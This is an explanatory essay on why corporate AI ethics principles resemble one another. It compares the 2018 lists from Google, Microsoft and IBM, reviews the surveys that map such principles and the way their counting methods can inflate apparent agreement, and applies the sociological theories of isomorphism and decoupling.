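# Why corporate AI ethics principles converge and what convergence reveals

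## What are corporate AI principles, and why does their similarity need explaining?

Corporate AI principles are public documents in which companies state how people ought to build and use artificial intelligence. Most are short lists of values, each explained in a sentence or a paragraph. Technology companies began publishing them in 2016, and software houses, electronics makers and banks followed. Fairness, transparency, accountability, privacy and safety recur across the lists, even though the companies sell different things to different customers and no law required them to publish principles in those first years.

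Zeng, Lu and Huangfu (2018) made an early collection of these documents in *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles*. They looked for texts that list an organisation's values and attitudes to AI item by item, and left out technical standards. Such a list can be very brief. Hagendorff (2019), in *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, put Microsoft's at 75 words and Google's at 882.

Corporate AI principles are easy to confuse with internal policies, technical standards and laws. A principle states a value, such as "AI systems should treat all people fairly," which appears in *The Future Computed* (2018), the book in which Microsoft explained its principles. Managers use an internal policy to turn that principle into work for their staff. Microsoft's policy, confusingly named the Responsible AI Standard, is based on its six principles. The company says its techniques against bias include reviewing training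 data and testing models on balanced demographic samples. A true technical standard comes from an outside body, such as the engineers' association IEEE, and specifies a method or measurement that any organisation can adopt. A law binds companies whether they agree with it or not, and a government can penalise those that break it.

Principles have no comparable backing. Google described its June 2018 list as "concrete standards" that would govern its research and products. CBS News reported at the time, in *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance*, that chief executive Sundar Pichai had not specified how the company would be held accountable for following them.

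### From lists of values to compulsory frameworks

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, published ten rules for AI in 2016, and Microsoft's *Our approach to responsible AI* traces the company's six principles of 2018 back to that year. The Partnership on AI, an association of large technology companies and nonprofit organisations, also issued its tenets in 2016. IBM published principles for what it called the Cognitive Era in January 2017. Banavar, then IBM's chief science officer for cognitive computing, gave their headings as purpose, transparency and opportunity. The British software company Sage and the AI laboratory DeepMind published lists in 2017, and Google, SAP and Sony did so in 2018. Ten of the 27 sets of principles that Zeng and colleagues gathered came from industry. *Principles to Practices for Responsible AI* (2020) reports that more than 20 firms had produced principles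 or similar documents by 2019.

Companies also appointed people to look after the principles. Microsoft's book describes a committee called AETHER, in which senior staff from engineering, research, consulting and law develop internal policies and respond to problems as they arise. IBM formed an AI Ethics Board, which began by defining the company's high-level principles. CEDA's *Operationalising responsible AI* describes how IBM surrounded the board with a privacy committee, a set of "focal points" and a network of advocates. It is much easier to learn that these bodies exist than how often any of them has stopped a product.

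In September 2023 companies began to publish a different sort of document, the frontier safety framework, which sets out how a developer will test its most capable models and what it will do if they prove dangerous. Most of these frameworks deal with severe harms, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, rather than issues like fairness in loan decisions. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, had introduced the idea earlier that year. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve published frameworks by December 2025, and according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) the number had more than doubled within that year.

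These documents also resemble one another, though less closely than lists of values might. All twelve provide for safeguards when a company releases a model. Nine define capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a model would pose a severe risk and need stronger protection. Eight set conditions for halting development. The twelve publishers include Microsoft and Google (through its DeepMind laboratory), but not IBM. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* records that IBM summarised its existing governance practices without publishing a framework for severe risks.

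California's Senate Bill 53, enacted on 29 September 2025, now requires the largest developers to write such a framework, publish it and comply with it. Violations carry civil penalties, according to *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in the AGORA database of AI legislation. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify* that under this design the companies, which hold most of the expertise, devise their own risk practices and disclose the evidence for them, while public bodies check the companies' claims. New York and Illinois have enacted related laws. The Illinois act, signed on 6 July 2026, adds an audit by an independent third party, a requirement that GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) found nowhere else in the United States.

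Companies and legislators have influenced each other. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* points out that much of the law, SB 53, codifies practices that major companies already claimed to follow. The law now requires companies to publish those practices. The older lists of values remain voluntary, since SB 53 concerns catastrophic risk and does not require anyone to publish a principle on fairness.

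### Google, Microsoft and IBM in 2018

Three well-known, similar lists of corporate AI principles came out in 2018. Microsoft announced its list on 17 January, Google published *AI at Google: our principles* in June, and IBM issued its Principles for Trust and Transparency.

| | Google | Microsoft | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Seven objectives and four areas of refusal | Six principles | Three principles |
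| Fairness | Avoid creating or reinforcing unfair bias | Treat all people fairly | No separate principle; a promise to test for bias appears under transparency |
| Safety | Build and test for safety | Perform reliably and safely | Security of data only |
| Privacy | Notice, consent and control over the use of data | Be secure and respect privacy | Clients own their data and the insights from it |
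| Transparency | No separate principle; "relevant explanations" appear under accountability | Be understandable | Be transparent and explainable |
| Accountability | Human control, with opportunities for feedback and appeal | Designers and deployers answer for their systems | No separate principle |
| Found only here | Refusal of weapons and some surveillance; scientific excellence | Inclusiveness as a principle; a named internal committee | No "backdoors" for governments; client ownership of insights |

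All three companies address bias, privacy and the need to explain what a system does, and all three want people to stay in charge. IBM says the purpose of AI is to augment human intelligence, and Microsoft also uses "augment" in its passage on reliability. Google and Microsoft have headings for safety and accountability, but IBM does not. Whether IBM's list matches the others therefore depends on whether one counts headings or sentences. Researchers face this choice in any principle-mapping survey, a study that collects such documents and counts the values in them.

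Companies also use the same word for different commitments. Microsoft's fairness principle is close to a rule that a system advising on medical treatment or loans should make the same recommendation for everyone with similar symptoms or finances. Google says it will "seek to avoid" unjust impacts, and adds that people in different cultures distinguish fair from unfair bias differently. IBM says that no one can eliminate bias entirely and promises continual testing. Meeting these three commitments would require different work from an engineer. On privacy, Google writes about notice and consent, while IBM writes mostly about business clients, who want assurance that a supplier will not exploit their data.

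The promises that only one company makes tend to be more definite than the shared ones. IBM says it puts no backdoors in its products for any government agency and hands over no encryption keys or source code for access to client data. In 2018 Google ruled out weapons whose principal purpose is to injure people, surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms, and technologies whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. It also ruled out technologies likely to cause overall harm, but allowed itself to proceed where it believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. In the same text, it said it would keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment and search and rescue. Google has since rewritten this list, but an outsider could at least have asked whether a given contract broke the 2018 version, which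 is difficult to do with a promise to "seek to avoid" something.

### Possible reasons for the match

Perhaps the companies faced the same problems. All three sold systems that learn from data, much of it about people. This data contains private information and old prejudices, and the resulting system's reasoning can be hard to follow. Microsoft gives the example of a recruitment tool that learns from public employment records that most software developers are male, and so favours men. A company that ran into this could write a principle on fairness without having seen a competitor's. The three lists fit this account reasonably well, because they overlap where the companies use the same technology, while their differences reflect differences in business, as with IBM and its clients' data.

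Alternatively, the same outsiders may have pushed all the companies towards similar principles. Governments, large customers, investors and journalists make similar demands of every big technology company, and both Microsoft and IBM refer in their texts to the European Union's data protection law. The best-known case of pressure from 2018, over Project Maven, helps explain a difference between the lists but tells us little about why the rest of them agrees. Under that project, Google had been developing AI for the Pentagon to analyse drone footage. *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018), published on the day Google's principles came out, reports that thousands of its employees signed a petition against the work in April and dozens resigned the following month. This history largely explains Google's clause on weapons, but neither Microsoft nor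 IBM included such a clause, and much of the pressure came from Google's own staff.

Companies may also have copied one another. IBM invited this by urging all technology companies to adopt similar principles and offering its own as a roadmap. Google's list appeared about five months after Microsoft's, which is consistent with copying but doesn't prove it, since both companies may have drawn on the same experts. Google, Microsoft and IBM all belonged to the Partnership on AI. Microsoft's book credits an annual research conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning with raising awareness of bias, and those first three terms are also headings in Microsoft's list of six. It is hard to tell from the published texts alone whether one company took a phrase from another or both took it from the same researchers.

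A less flattering explanation is that companies wrote principles to forestall regulation. Hagendorff argues that industry guidelines serve to suggest to legislators that self-governance is enough and specific laws are unnecessary. *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)* likewise describes private-sector documents as mostly aimed at self-regulation that would pre-empt stringent rules. It cautions that when a document doesn't state its motives, readers can only make a best guess.

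In the foreword to Microsoft's book, Brad Smith and Harry Shum call it "unrealistic and even misguided" to think that principles and best practices are enough, and they predict a new generation of laws. They want agreement on principles first, then best practices, then legislation, and they expect this to take more than a couple of years. That may be sensible advice about a young technology, a request for delay, or both. *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 5)* (2021) treats motives as mixed, since a real wish for responsible outcomes can exist alongside competition and a desire to look like a leader.

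Sociologists use the term isomorphism for the process by which organisations in one field come to resemble each other, and they classify these causes more strictly. None of the causes determines whether a company acts on the principles it has published. A firm that copied its list from a competitor may later hire specialists and test every product, while one that worked out its own principles may never apply them. Even a company that only wanted to avoid legislation might find that it needed real tests to be believed.

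Critics suspected early on that the 2018 documents were empty. MIT Media Lab's *Beware corporate machinewashing of AI* discusses the Google and Microsoft texts alongside "greenwashing", the older habit of advertising environmental virtue without practising it. The suspicion is fair, but the similarity of the texts does not support it, because companies that sincerely followed the same practices would also publish similar lists. Companies can also follow such practices without publishing a list. Hagendorff observed in 2019 that Facebook had not yet published systematic AI guidelines, but in the same paper named it among the companies that already offered tools for reducing bias.

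Why the texts match and whether companies follow them are separate questions. To answer the first, researchers can look at the texts' dates, drafts and borrowed wording, the careers of the people who wrote them, and what governments and customers were asking for at the time. To answer the second, they have to look inside the companies, at what engineers do differently because of a principle, at test results, and at which products or contracts a company changed, delayed or turned down.

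## How similar are the principles, and how is similarity measured?

By early 2018 Jessica Fjeld, who later led one of the best-known surveys of AI principles, felt that she was hearing about a new set every other day. In a Berkman Klein Center interview, *Jessica Fjeld on a New Berkman Klein Study of AI Ethical Principles* (2020), she recalls that she could recognise a recurring vocabulary but couldn't tell how similar the documents were. Other researchers had the same problem, and most claims about convergence still go back to the surveys mapping these principles that they and Fjeld published over the next few years.

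The surveys show real agreement on a few headings, including fairness, transparency and privacy. They show less about companies, which wrote only about a quarter of the documents in the larger samples. The percentages also depend heavily on which documents the researchers collected and which labels they treated as equivalent.

### How a mapping survey works

Researchers first had to find the documents, because there was no central database of AI principles. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, describe their search in enough detail for a reader to repeat it. They started with four web pages that collected links to such texts and found 27 usable documents. Then they searched Google for six phrases, such as "AI principles" and "ethical AI", after logging out and clearing their cookies so that Google would not personalize the results. Screening up to 200 results for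 each phrase added 28 documents. The reference lists of these documents led to 17 more, and monitoring new publications until 23 April 2019 added the last 12, for a total of 84.

The teams used different rules to decide which of the documents they found to include. Jobin's team required a text to come from an institution, refer to AI or a related concept in its title or description, and express a moral preference for some course of action. It also had to be in English, German, French, Italian or Greek. Hagendorff excluded most corporate policies but kept the short lists from Google, Microsoft, DeepMind and IBM, because media coverage had made them well known. Schiff, Borenstein and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics in the Public, Private, and NGO Sectors*, began with 224 candidates and kept 112. They dropped texts whose subject was too broad, such as data ethics, or too narrow, such as self-driving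 cars.

The next step is coding, in which a researcher reads each document and attaches a short label, or code, to every relevant passage. One member of Jobin's team attached 3,457 codes, of which 1,180 concerned ethical principles. Two researchers then merged the codes into broader categories, using the existing literature on ethics as a guide. For example, "explainability", "interpretability" and "disclosure" all became transparency. They arrived at thirteen categories and folded two into others, which left eleven.

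A document counts towards a principle if it contains at least one code from that category, so a document with a chapter on privacy counts the same as one with a single sentence on it. Hagendorff was stricter and required at least a paragraph of discussion. But he waived the rule for documents that consist entirely of brief mentions, so Microsoft's very short list got credit for single phrases.

Zeng and colleagues automated much of the reading. They chose ten topics and a set of keywords for each, then expanded the keyword lists using word2vec, which represents words as numbers so that words with similar uses are close together. They counted a topic as covered if any of its keywords appeared even once in a document.

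### The counts from 2018 to 2026

Five principles appear in more than half of the 84 documents that Jobin and colleagues collected, and none appears in all of them. Beneficence, meaning the promotion of good, appears in 41, just under half. Freedom and autonomy appear in 34, trust in 28, sustainability in 14, dignity in 13 and solidarity in 6.

Fjeld's team found far more agreement across eight themes in 36 prominent documents. Even the least common themes appear in 69 per cent of the documents, according to the results listed in *AI Ethics and Ordoliberalism 2.0* (Wörsdörfer, 2023). In 2023, Corrêa and colleagues assembled a collection of 200 documents from 37 countries. *Ethics Without Teeth?* (2026) reports that they identified 17 principles that each appear in more than a tenth of the documents.

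| Survey | Sample | Most frequent values |
|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues, 2018 | 27 documents, 10 from industry | Ten topics chosen in advance; only one document covers them all |
| Jobin and colleagues, 2019 | 84 documents, 19 from companies | Transparency 87%, justice and fairness 81%, non-maleficence (avoiding harm) 71%, responsibility 71%, privacy 56% |
| Hagendorff, 2019 | 21 documents, including lists from Google, Microsoft, DeepMind and IBM | Privacy, accountability and fairness, each in 17 documents (81%) |
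| Fjeld and colleagues, 2020 | 36 documents, about 22% from the private sector | Fairness 100%, privacy 97%, accountability 97%, transparency 94%, safety and security 81%, professional responsibility 78%, human control 69%, human values 69% |
| Schiff and colleagues, 2021 | 112 documents, 26 from the private sector | Social responsibility, transparency, bias and fairness, privacy, safety and reliability |
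| Corrêa and colleagues, 2023 | 200 documents in five languages | Transparency for governments, reliability for companies, fairness for civil society groups |

The rows share a core of fairness, transparency and privacy, with accountability and safety close behind, but they differ in how often these principles appear. Privacy appears in 56 per cent of Jobin's documents and 97 per cent of Fjeld's, though the two surveys came out within about a year of each other. Wörsdörfer also cites a 2022 review of 47 guidelines by Attard-Frost and colleagues, in which themes of fairness and accountability appear in only 20 documents and transparency in 14. To get such different results, the teams must have collected different documents, counted different things, or both.

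Later papers sometimes combine the surveys, which hides their differences in method. *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (2025) tabulates the "converging" principles in earlier reviews and lists ten for Zeng's survey. Zeng's team picked those ten topics before counting anything, and complained that most of their documents omitted one of them, artificial general intelligence and superintelligence.

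*Ethics by Configuration* (October 2026) counts principles in a different kind of text, the configuration files in which software developers write standing instructions for coding agents (AI systems that write and edit programs). Of the 40,079 files it covers, 39.4 per cent contain at least one statement related to ethics, and most of those statements concern just four of the study's eight principles. In one type of file, privacy, security, accountability and reliability make up most of the ethical content, and fairness doesn't appear at all. The files are working instructions rather than promises to the public, so they should be counted separately from corporate principles. But they suggest that developers include fewer of the standard principles when they write instructions for an AI system with a specific task.

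### Company documents on their own

Companies published only 19 of Jobin's 84 documents, including two each from Microsoft, IBM and Intel. The headline percentages therefore mostly reflect documents from governments, universities, professional bodies and campaign groups. A survey would have to count the corporate texts separately to show how similar they are.

Schiff and colleagues provide the most careful comparison. They compared 54 documents from the public sector, 26 from the private sector and 32 from non-governmental organisations, which included universities and professional associations. They scored each document on 25 topics, with 0 for absent, 1 for a passing mention and 2 for substantive treatment. One person coded every document, a second person coded each one separately, and the coders spent more than 40 hours resolving their differences.

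The five topics with the highest average scores mattered to all three sectors, so companies share in the general agreement. But their documents cover fewer topics, averaging 12 of the 25, against 16.6 for public bodies and 15.5 for non-governmental organisations. They also score lower on depth, at 0.76 against 1.02 for each of the others, mostly because missing topics count as zeros. When Schiff's team left out missing topics, all three sectors scored between 1.5 and 1.63, which means companies treated the topics they did include in similar depth.

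Length may explain part of this. Private-sector documents averaged 14 pages, compared with 39 for public bodies and 46 for non-governmental organisations. A shorter text has less room for topics such as cultural sensitivity or the psychological effects of chatbots. But Schiff's team point out that companies choose how much to write. They also choose whom to consult, and about three-quarters of the corporate documents came out of closed processes, with no sign of wider participation. Only one in five discussed a law in any detail.

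Companies often favoured topics that engineers can address with technical fixes, such as algorithmic bias and transparency. Non-governmental organisations gave more attention than companies to accountability, misinformation and hostile uses of AI, and governments wrote more about unemployment and economic growth. Hagendorff noticed a similar pattern across his whole sample, in which the most common issues were those for which technical fixes exist or are being developed. According to his table, none of the lists from Google, Microsoft, DeepMind and IBM covers the future of employment, although the joint tenets of the Partnership on AI do. Only one of his 21 documents, a report by the research institute AI Now, covers AI's hidden use of poorly paid labour, energy and materials.

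Hagendorff's averages overstate how many issues company guidelines cover. Guidelines from industry contain 9.1 distinct issues on average, compared with 10.5 for those from science. But his industry group includes two documents from the IEEE, with 14 and 18 issues. The four lists from individual companies contain six issues each.

Zeng's team also compared sectors and found that companies wrote more about collaboration than other authors did, and less about privacy and security. They suggested that companies avoid privacy and security because these subjects are sensitive for them, but this is a guess based on only ten documents. The comparison also depends on which organizations count as industry. Zeng's team grouped the Partnership on AI and a technology trade association with academic and nonprofit bodies, and grouped OpenAI, which then described itself as a nonprofit research company,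 with industry. Hagendorff classified all three the opposite way.

The figures from Corrêa's larger collection also point to different priorities across kinds of organisation, with strong agreement within each kind. Reliability was the most common principle in corporate documents, at 87.5 per cent. Governments most often included transparency (89.5 per cent), and civil society groups most often included fairness (88.2 per cent).

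### How merging labels creates agreement

Suppose that four labels, "explainability", "interpretability", "disclosure" and "openness", each appear in 40 per cent of documents, independently of one another. The chance that a document lacks all four is 0.6⁴, or about 13 per cent. If a researcher merges the labels into one category called "transparency", that category appears in about 87 per cent of documents. Merging the labels turns four minority concerns into a near-consensus, even though the texts are the same.

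Two documents in the merged category may have no label in common. Under the same assumptions, both documents in a random pair contain any given label with probability 0.16, so the pair shares at least one of the four labels with probability 1 − 0.84⁴, or about 50 per cent. Both documents fall into the merged category with probability of about 76 per cent. So about a third of the pairs that a survey would count as agreeing on transparency have no label in common.

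Real labels are not independent, and the size of the effect depends on how they overlap. Merging would add nothing if the same 40 per cent of documents contained all four labels, but the merged share could reach 100 per cent if authors tended to pick one label in place of another.

In Jobin's published list of codes, the category of justice and fairness combines sixteen entries, including equality, diversity, accessibility, reversibility and redress, and covers 81 per cent of the documents. Sixteen independent labels that each appeared in only a tenth of the documents would together cover the same share, because 1 − 0.9¹⁶ is also 81 per cent. The real codes surely appeared more often and overlapped more, since "fairness" is a common word, but the percentage alone doesn't show whether the documents share one idea or mention different, loosely related ones. The figure for privacy, 56 per cent,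 is the lowest among the five leading principles but probably the most reliable, because that category combines only two entries, one for privacy and one for personal or private information.

Keeping all terms separate would cause the opposite error. Authors who ask for "interpretable" systems usually want much the same thing as those who ask for "explainable" ones, and separate counts would hide their agreement. When Zeng's team lengthened their keyword lists, the number of topics they found rose significantly, so they considered the longer lists more accurate. They also found words that a computer can easily misclassify, such as "race", which refers to competition between countries in one document and to discrimination in another.

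Schiff's 25 topics partly test whether the convergence comes from merging similar ideas, because the team deliberately separated ideas that others had merged, such as bias and inequality, or transparency and explainability. The familiar core remained, so merging cannot have produced all of the convergence. But accountability dropped out of the top five, and the vague topic of social responsibility entered it. At the other extreme, Schiff's team cite Floridi and Cowls, who fitted 47 principles into five categories, four of them taken from medical ethics. Almost any set of principles would appear to converge when sorted into categories that broad.

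*Ethics Without Teeth?* examines 54 declarations on AI ethics from 2017 to 2025, 45 from national governments and nine from major global actors such as the OECD and the European Union. Its abstract reports "universal adoption" of societal well-being, fairness, accountability and privacy, at 100 per cent. That figure results from merging and from an unusual benchmark, which compares the principles found in more than half of a region's declarations with those found in more than half of the global ones. The shares of individual declarations that include these principles are lower. Only 50 per cent of the European declarations include privacy, and 63 per cent include accountability.

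A single researcher did all the coding. The paper says a check by another coder was unnecessary because the researcher took the principles straight from each declaration's own list. But the researcher also had to judge which labels belonged together. "Do no harm" and "beneficence", for instance, both went into categories of well-being, while Jobin's team treated avoiding harm and doing good as separate principles and found the first in 60 documents and the second in 41. The sample also contains no corporate documents, so even if the 100 per cent figure were correct, it would describe agreement among states and international bodies rather than firms.

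Careful readers can also disagree about a single heading. Evers's *Talking Past Each Other?* (2024) lists accountability among Google's principles, while Hagendorff's table marks Google for human oversight but not accountability. Google's text puts human control and accountability in the same principle, so either reading is defensible, but they give different totals.

### Documents that the surveys miss

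The surveys are not fully independent, because they cover many of the same documents. When a new survey confirms an old one, part of the agreement comes from reading the same texts again. At least 20 of Zeng's 27 documents are also in Jobin's 84, as are most of Hagendorff's 21. The lists from Google, Microsoft, DeepMind and OpenAI are in all three. Schiff's team checked their collection against Jobin's, and *Ethics Without Teeth?* covers national declarations that were prominent in earlier comparative studies.

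Language also limits which documents the studies cover. The United States and the United Kingdom produced 34 of Jobin's documents, while African and South American countries are represented only through international bodies. China is missing from Jobin's list of countries, and none of Zeng's ten industry documents comes from a Chinese company, although researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences collected them. Schiff's team read only documents in English or with a good enough translation. Jobin and colleagues acknowledge that language may have skewed their sample. This matters for convergence because organisations that publish in English are also more likely to read one another's work.

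Searching for "AI principles" and "ethical AI" similarly finds organisations that already use those phrases. A manufacturer that deals with faulty algorithms in a product quality manual, without mentioning ethics, would probably not appear in the search or meet the inclusion rules.

Mapping surveys count documents, so they leave out companies that publish no principles. If twenty of a hundred companies publish principles and eighteen of those include fairness, a survey would report fairness in 90 per cent of documents, although only 18 per cent of the companies had publicly committed to it. According to Hagendorff, Twitter and Facebook had published no principles in 2019. Measuring the share of technology companies with any principles would require starting from a list of companies.

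The samples are also old. Schiff's team stopped collecting in July 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT was released. Their figures are good evidence about the period when companies were writing their first lists of principles, but much weaker evidence about what companies publish now.

### Agreement on words and agreement on meanings

Alongside their counts, Jobin and colleagues reported that authors differed in four ways: how they interpret a principle, why they think it matters, which issues and people they apply it to, and how they think it should be put into practice. Jobin and colleagues never claimed that their five leading principles meant the same thing everywhere.

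Transparency, their most frequent principle, shows all four. Authors disagreed about what an organisation should disclose, suggesting source code, the use of data, the limits of a system and the money invested in it, among other things. Many valued transparency as a way to reduce harm, while others wanted it for legal reasons, to win trust or to support democracy. Some applied it to automated decisions and others to conversations between people and machines. To achieve it, data protection offices and nonprofit organisations mostly proposed audits, while technical solutions came mostly from the private sector. An audit lets an outsider examine the company, whereas a technical tool for explaining a model's output can leave the company in control of what anyone sees.

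Responsibility is hardly clearer, since few documents define it and different authors assign it to developers, designers, institutions or industry as a whole. They also disagree on whether an AI system can itself be accountable or whether only humans can be. Corporate texts refer to discrimination much less than to fairness or unwanted bias, perhaps because the term "discrimination" has legal consequences in many countries, though Jobin's team do not offer that explanation.

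Principles can also conflict. Some authors want larger and more varied datasets to reduce bias, but protecting privacy means giving individuals more control over their data. Two companies could publish identical lists of principles and still build different products because they resolved this conflict differently. Jobin's team found little guidance on which principle should take priority, and a survey that marks each principle as present or absent would not record such guidance anyway.

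Evers compares texts by the European Commission, Google and Microsoft, and distinguishes "lexical congruence" (shared wording) from "semantic congruence" (shared meaning and assumptions). The wording matched closely, except that Google had no separate heading for transparency.

The meanings matched less well. The Commission's version of transparency included keeping records that let a specialist trace how a system reached its decision, telling people when they are dealing with a machine, and some openness about the system's business model. Microsoft wanted operators to be open about how and why they use AI, and people to be able to understand what a system does. Google promised relevant explanations and a chance to appeal. On fairness, all three focused on bias and technical ways to reduce it, but only the Commission extended fairness to markets, including price collusion.

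Evers nevertheless judged the overall agreement on these two principles to be fairly high. One reason she gives is that the companies wrote so abstractly that a reader can't tell whether they accepted the Commission's more specific demands. Vague text tends to pass for agreement because it is hard to contradict. The differences became easier to see when the Commission proposed binding rules in 2021. Google, Microsoft and the Commission all favoured regulation in proportion to risk, but the companies wanted separate rules for each sector and targets they could meet in their own way, while the Commission proposed one law for all sectors with detailed requirements. Evers studied only two companies and chose the passages herself, and she does not attribute the change to the proposal alone.

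Companies can also change their vocabulary over time, which a survey of one-off documents is likely to miss. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) examines 424 articles that OpenAI published on its website between December 2015 and July 2025. Only 16 of them, or 3.8 per cent, contain any form of the word "ethic". Eleven of the 16 use it once, and the article that uses it most announces a new compliance officer whose previous job title at Uber included "ethics". In the articles from 2024 alone, "safe" and its variants appear 687 times and "risk" appears 386 times.

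The gap between "ethics" and "safe" is too large for any plausible correction to close, but the two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 16 for "ethics" is a count of articles and the 687 for "safe" is a count of mentions. Wilfley's team also give yearly figures for "ethics", which peak at seven in 2024 and total 16. Five articles use the word more than once, so there must be at least 21 mentions. The yearly figures therefore probably leave out some forms of the word or count articles instead.

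OpenAI's researchers wrote differently for other researchers. Some form of "ethic" appears in 31 (17.2 per cent) of the 180 publications that Wilfley's team reviewed, and two of the three texts that use it most had outside co-authors. The choice of words evidently depends on the audience and the co-authors. Wilfley and colleagues conclude that OpenAI absorbed ethics into a narrower language of safety and risk, and they call this ethics washing, the use of ethical statements to look responsible without acting on them. The shift in language is well supported, but the charge of ethics washing needs evidence about what OpenAI did, because a company can work on bias or privacy without using the word "ethics". One company's website also doesn't show that the rest of the industry made the same change.

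Their figures for "policy" show how word counts can mislead when the words aren't read in context. The term appears 143 times in OpenAI's articles from 2017 and 122 times in those from 2024, but these similar counts don't reflect a steady interest in rules and government. In the earlier articles it mostly has a technical meaning from reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and error, where a policy is the rule a program uses to choose its next action. By 2024 OpenAI was increasingly using it for safety policies, usage policies and proposals to governments.

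## What does theory predict about why organisations grow alike?

Sociologists were asking why organisations resemble one another decades before any company published AI principles. Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell gave the best-known answer in 1983 in *The Iron Cage Revisited*, which became the most cited paper in its journal's history, according to Stanford GSB's *Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity*. Powell had noticed colourfully dressed students going into the bathrooms before job interviews and coming out in muted business clothes, and he and DiMaggio wanted to understand what causes this kind of conformity.

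Earlier theorists explained the similarity between organisations by efficiency. Organisations in the same market face the same technical demands, so the survivors tend to share whatever form works best. DiMaggio and Powell accepted that efficiency might explain the early adoption of an innovation. But they argued that organisations in an established field also adapt to what others expect of them, whether or not the change improves their work. An established field is a recognised area of activity with its own suppliers, customers, regulators and competitors.

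### Coercive, mimetic and normative isomorphism

Coercive isomorphism results from pressure by organisations on which others depend. The 1983 definition, quoted by the cancer-prevention research network CPCRN, covers formal and informal pressure, including the cultural expectations of the surrounding society. A law is the clearest example. *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling* (Boxenbaum and Jonsson, 2017) also gives the example of a company that needs ISO certification before it can become a supplier. By the same reasoning, a large customer that asks every software vendor for a statement on AI fairness exerts coercive pressure, even though no vendor has to sell to it.

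Mimetic isomorphism arises from uncertainty. Managers who don't know what works often copy an organisation that looks successful or influential. Normative isomorphism comes mainly from the professions. People who took similar degrees and attend the same conferences bring similar ideas of good practice to the companies that hire them.

DiMaggio and Powell derived a dozen hypotheses from these pressures. They expected an organisation to copy others more when its goals are ambiguous or when nobody is sure how to achieve them. They also expected it to resemble the rest of its field more closely if it picks managers by academic credentials or if its managers take part in trade and professional associations. A company writing its first fairness principle in 2018 could easily have met all of these conditions.

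The three pressures overlap in practice, as DiMaggio and Powell warned. Boxenbaum and Jonsson describe research by Still and Strang on a large bank that was looking for practices to imitate. The bank chose highly prestigious firms, as the mimetic account predicts, but it also chose firms from which it had recruited executives. When an executive brings a former employer's habits to a new firm, that influence is hard to classify as just one of the three pressures.

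The evidence that organisations converge is thinner than the paper's fame suggests. Boxenbaum and Jonsson report that most studies assume organisations in a field grow alike, and only a few test this. The results of those few vary with what the researchers examined. American schools resembled one another more at the higher administrative levels than at those nearer to teaching, while the programmes of American colleges became less alike as their field matured. In a study of British public organisations, Ashworth, Boyne and Delbridge found a high degree of isomorphism when they measured compliance with outside pressure, and much less when they measured convergence on a common practice. The theory did not require convergence everywhere, either. Beckert (2010), in *Institutional Isomorphism Revisited*, points out that DiMaggio and Powell never claimed that isomorphism matters more than the opposite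 process.

The finding about schools is the most relevant to AI principles, because these documents are far removed from engineers' daily work. If the pattern carries over, companies' published principles should be more alike than the ways their teams choose data or test models.

### Why organisations separate policy from practice

In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) had already explained how organisations could look alike on paper but work differently. They argued that modern societies hold strong beliefs about what a proper organisation contains, such as a personnel department, a safety programme or a research unit. They called these beliefs myths because people accept them without checking whether the department or programme achieves anything. An organisation that adopts the expected parts gains legitimacy, which brings it funding, customers and some protection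 when things go wrong. One that leaves them out looks negligent, a charge that an employer can avoid, for example, by putting up a "No Smoking" sign, even if nobody enforces it.

General rules often fit particular jobs badly, and rules from different sources can conflict. An organisation could refuse to conform, but it would lose support. It could admit that its structure doesn't suit its work, or promise reform, but either would discredit its current structure. Meyer and Rowan thought that organisations instead tend to decouple, keeping the official structure while staff do the work in whatever way is practical. Managers delegate to professionals, leave goals vague and avoid collecting data on results. In their examples, a hospital's goal is to treat patients rather than cure them, and a school's is to produce students rather than learning.

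Decoupling also depends on what Meyer and Rowan call a logic of confidence and good faith, in which staff and outsiders assume that everyone is doing their job properly. They therefore predicted that organisations that decouple would try to minimise inspection. Researchers could look for this at an AI company by checking, for example, whether it lets outsiders test its products against its principles.

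However, isomorphism does not imply decoupling. Meyer and Rowan expected a gap between structure and activity where an organisation's survival depends on conforming to outside expectations and conforming gets in the way of the work. They placed organisations on a continuum. At one end, producers whose output customers can easily inspect have to keep structure and activity closely aligned. At the other end are organisations such as schools, whose results are hard to appraise. A company that copies a rival's policy may still follow it, especially if that is easy to do. Boxenbaum and Jonsson found surprisingly little research on how isomorphism and decoupling relate, although the two ideas developed together.

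AI principles probably lie towards the school end of the continuum. An outsider can see that a chatbot is slow, but usually can't see whether a lender's model treats two groups of applicants fairly. That difficulty makes decoupling easier, but it doesn't show that any particular company has done it.

Decoupling need not be deceitful, either. Meyer and Rowan wrote that the confidence it relies on is "in no way fraudulent", since committed staff often work hard behind the scenes to make things run. In *Faking It or Muddling Through?*, Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012) studied 17 multinational corporations through 359 interviews with people inside and outside them. They found that firms under identical pressures decoupled policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. When firms let local units respond without coordination, some gaps were intentional and others emerged unintentionally.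 A gap can therefore come from symbolic adoption, in which a company adopts a policy for the approval it brings and leaves its practice unchanged, but it could also arise because product teams each interpret "fairness" for themselves.

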